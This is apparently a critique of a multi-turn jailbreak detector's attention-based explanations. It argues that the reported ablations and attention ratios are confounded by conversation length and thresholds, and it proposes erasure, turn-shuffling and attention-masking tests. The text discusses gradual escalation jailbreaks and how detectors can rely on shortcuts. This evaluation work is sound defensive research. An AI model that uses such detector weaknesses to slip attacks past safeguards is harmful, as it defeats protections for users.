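The 16.5-point gap could come entirely from the mixing of turns before the pooling, in which case equal pooling weights would work just as well. The mean-pooling version averages the turn summaries and passes the result to a linear classifier, so it also lacks the whole second transformer, including its self-attention, cross-attention, position and role vectors, and further trained layers. It can't represent how one turn relates to another. No version removes only attentive pooling or makes its weights equal, so the gap doesn't measure the value of unequal weights.

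The cross-attention result fits the escalation reading least well. Its maps have the most extreme ratios, supposedly because cross-attention finds harmful requests in late user turns. But removing cross-attention lowers recall by only 1.3 points, while the number of safe conversations flagged rises from about 230 to 415. At the fixed threshold of 0.5, cross-attention seems to help mainly by clearing safe conversations. If the threshold were set to hold false alarms at 2.8%, the version without cross-attention would lose more recall, so the 1.3 points understate how much cross-attention helps find jailbreaks. The 1.3-point drop is also hard to distinguish from chance, because the paper reports only one figure per version, and recall with three layers was 89.8%, lower than with one or two.

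Better detection would not show that the turn with the highest attention weight decided any one label. *Beyond Unsafe Detection* (Subramanian, Islam and Khan, 2026) describes a similar detector for which the version that was better at detection highlighted evidence that had less effect on its decisions. This detector also encodes turns separately and lets them attend to one another in a second transformer, but its explanations come from additional outputs trained to score turns and words as evidence, not from attention weights. Deleting the top-scoring 15% of the user's words changed the decision from unsafe to safe in 48.4% of the unsafe test conversations. Without the layers that connect the turns, the figure was only 17.0%, although average precision was higher, at 97.5% against 94.5%. That version's decisions may simply be harder to change, since the comparison gives no result for random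 deletions in it. Still, a developer who compared the two on detection alone would have chosen the version without those layers.

### Experiments that would test the reading

As a first check, which needs no new predictions, Hu and colleagues could plot the measured ratio next to the ratio that equal weights would produce on the same 1,000 conversations, and show how many conversations contribute to each position. For cross-attention, the comparison should give every token equal weight, to allow for long messages. Counting positions from the end of the conversation would show whether the last message gets extra weight.

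They could then repeat the analysis on safe and jailbreak conversations of the same length, since a difference in length can reveal the class by itself. *Stateful Guardrails for Multi-Turn LLM Systems* (Mishra, Chukkapalli and Naik, 2026) examines one collection in which every gradual attack has three user turns and every other conversation has one, so counting turns separates the classes perfectly. In its own benchmark, all conversations have eight user turns.

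A classifier can still pick up a conversation's length after the turn count is removed from its input. In *PsychoPass*, Ozmen and Majumdar (2026) predicted whether an attack would succeed from the path the conversation takes through a space of text vectors. The AUROC, the chance that a random successful attack scores higher than a random failed one, was 0.991 with or without the turn count as an input, because longer conversations have longer paths. When they kept only conversations with at least six turns and cut them all to six, the AUROC fell to between 0.65 and 0.70. They recommend reporting results both with and without equalizing conversation lengths. For a jailbreak detector, cutting conversations is a crude solution, because the harmful request may come after the cut.

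Choosing safe conversations of suitable length avoids that problem. *Does the Unsafe Gradient Survive a Conversation?* (2026) samples 2,000 real conversations to match the attacks' distribution of lengths, and reports that an earlier set of short, clean, computer-written conversations made detectors look better than they were. *SafeDream* (2026) has a language model write a harmless conversation on the topic of each attack, with a similar number of turns. This also controls for subject matter, but a detector might learn to recognise the style of the model that wrote the safe half. Hu and colleagues included long harmless conversations to discourage the detector from using length, but they don't report how often it flagged them, which would directly test whether this worked.

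An erasure test can help show whether late user turns affect the decision. Deleting a turn would shorten the conversation and shift all later turns, so it is better to replace the turn with a neutral one. Subramanian and colleagues used neutral questions, such as asking for a summary of the discussion so far. Replacing the user turn that has the highest cross-attention weight should lower the jailbreak probability more than replacing another user turn of similar length and position. The reply to the original turn may still reveal the request, so the test should also be run with both the turn and its reply replaced. The detector encodes turns separately, so only the new turns have to pass through the large encoder.

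The most direct test of escalation is to change the order of the turns. Only the position signals give this detector information about order, because it encodes each turn separately and its attention is unmasked, so a developer can shuffle the positions without changing the text of any turn. If a conversation moves from a mild request to a harmful one and the probability stays the same when the order is reversed, the detector's decision didn't depend on escalation. Each question should move together with its answer so that the pairs stay intelligible. *Data Selection for Multi-turn Dialogue Instruction Tuning* (2026) shuffles training dialogues this way. The last user turn should stay in place, so that extra weight on the final message isn't mistaken for sensitivity to order. The test also needs shuffled safe conversations as a control, because any strange order might change the probability.

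A final experiment would alter the attention weights by preventing the conversation token from attending to late user turns and rescaling the remaining weights. If the jailbreak probability drops sharply, the blocked weights mattered. If it doesn't, the late turns may still have affected the decision through the vectors of other turns or through attentive pooling, which combines every turn's output just before the classifier. The test would have to block those routes one at a time to find out which ones the detector uses.
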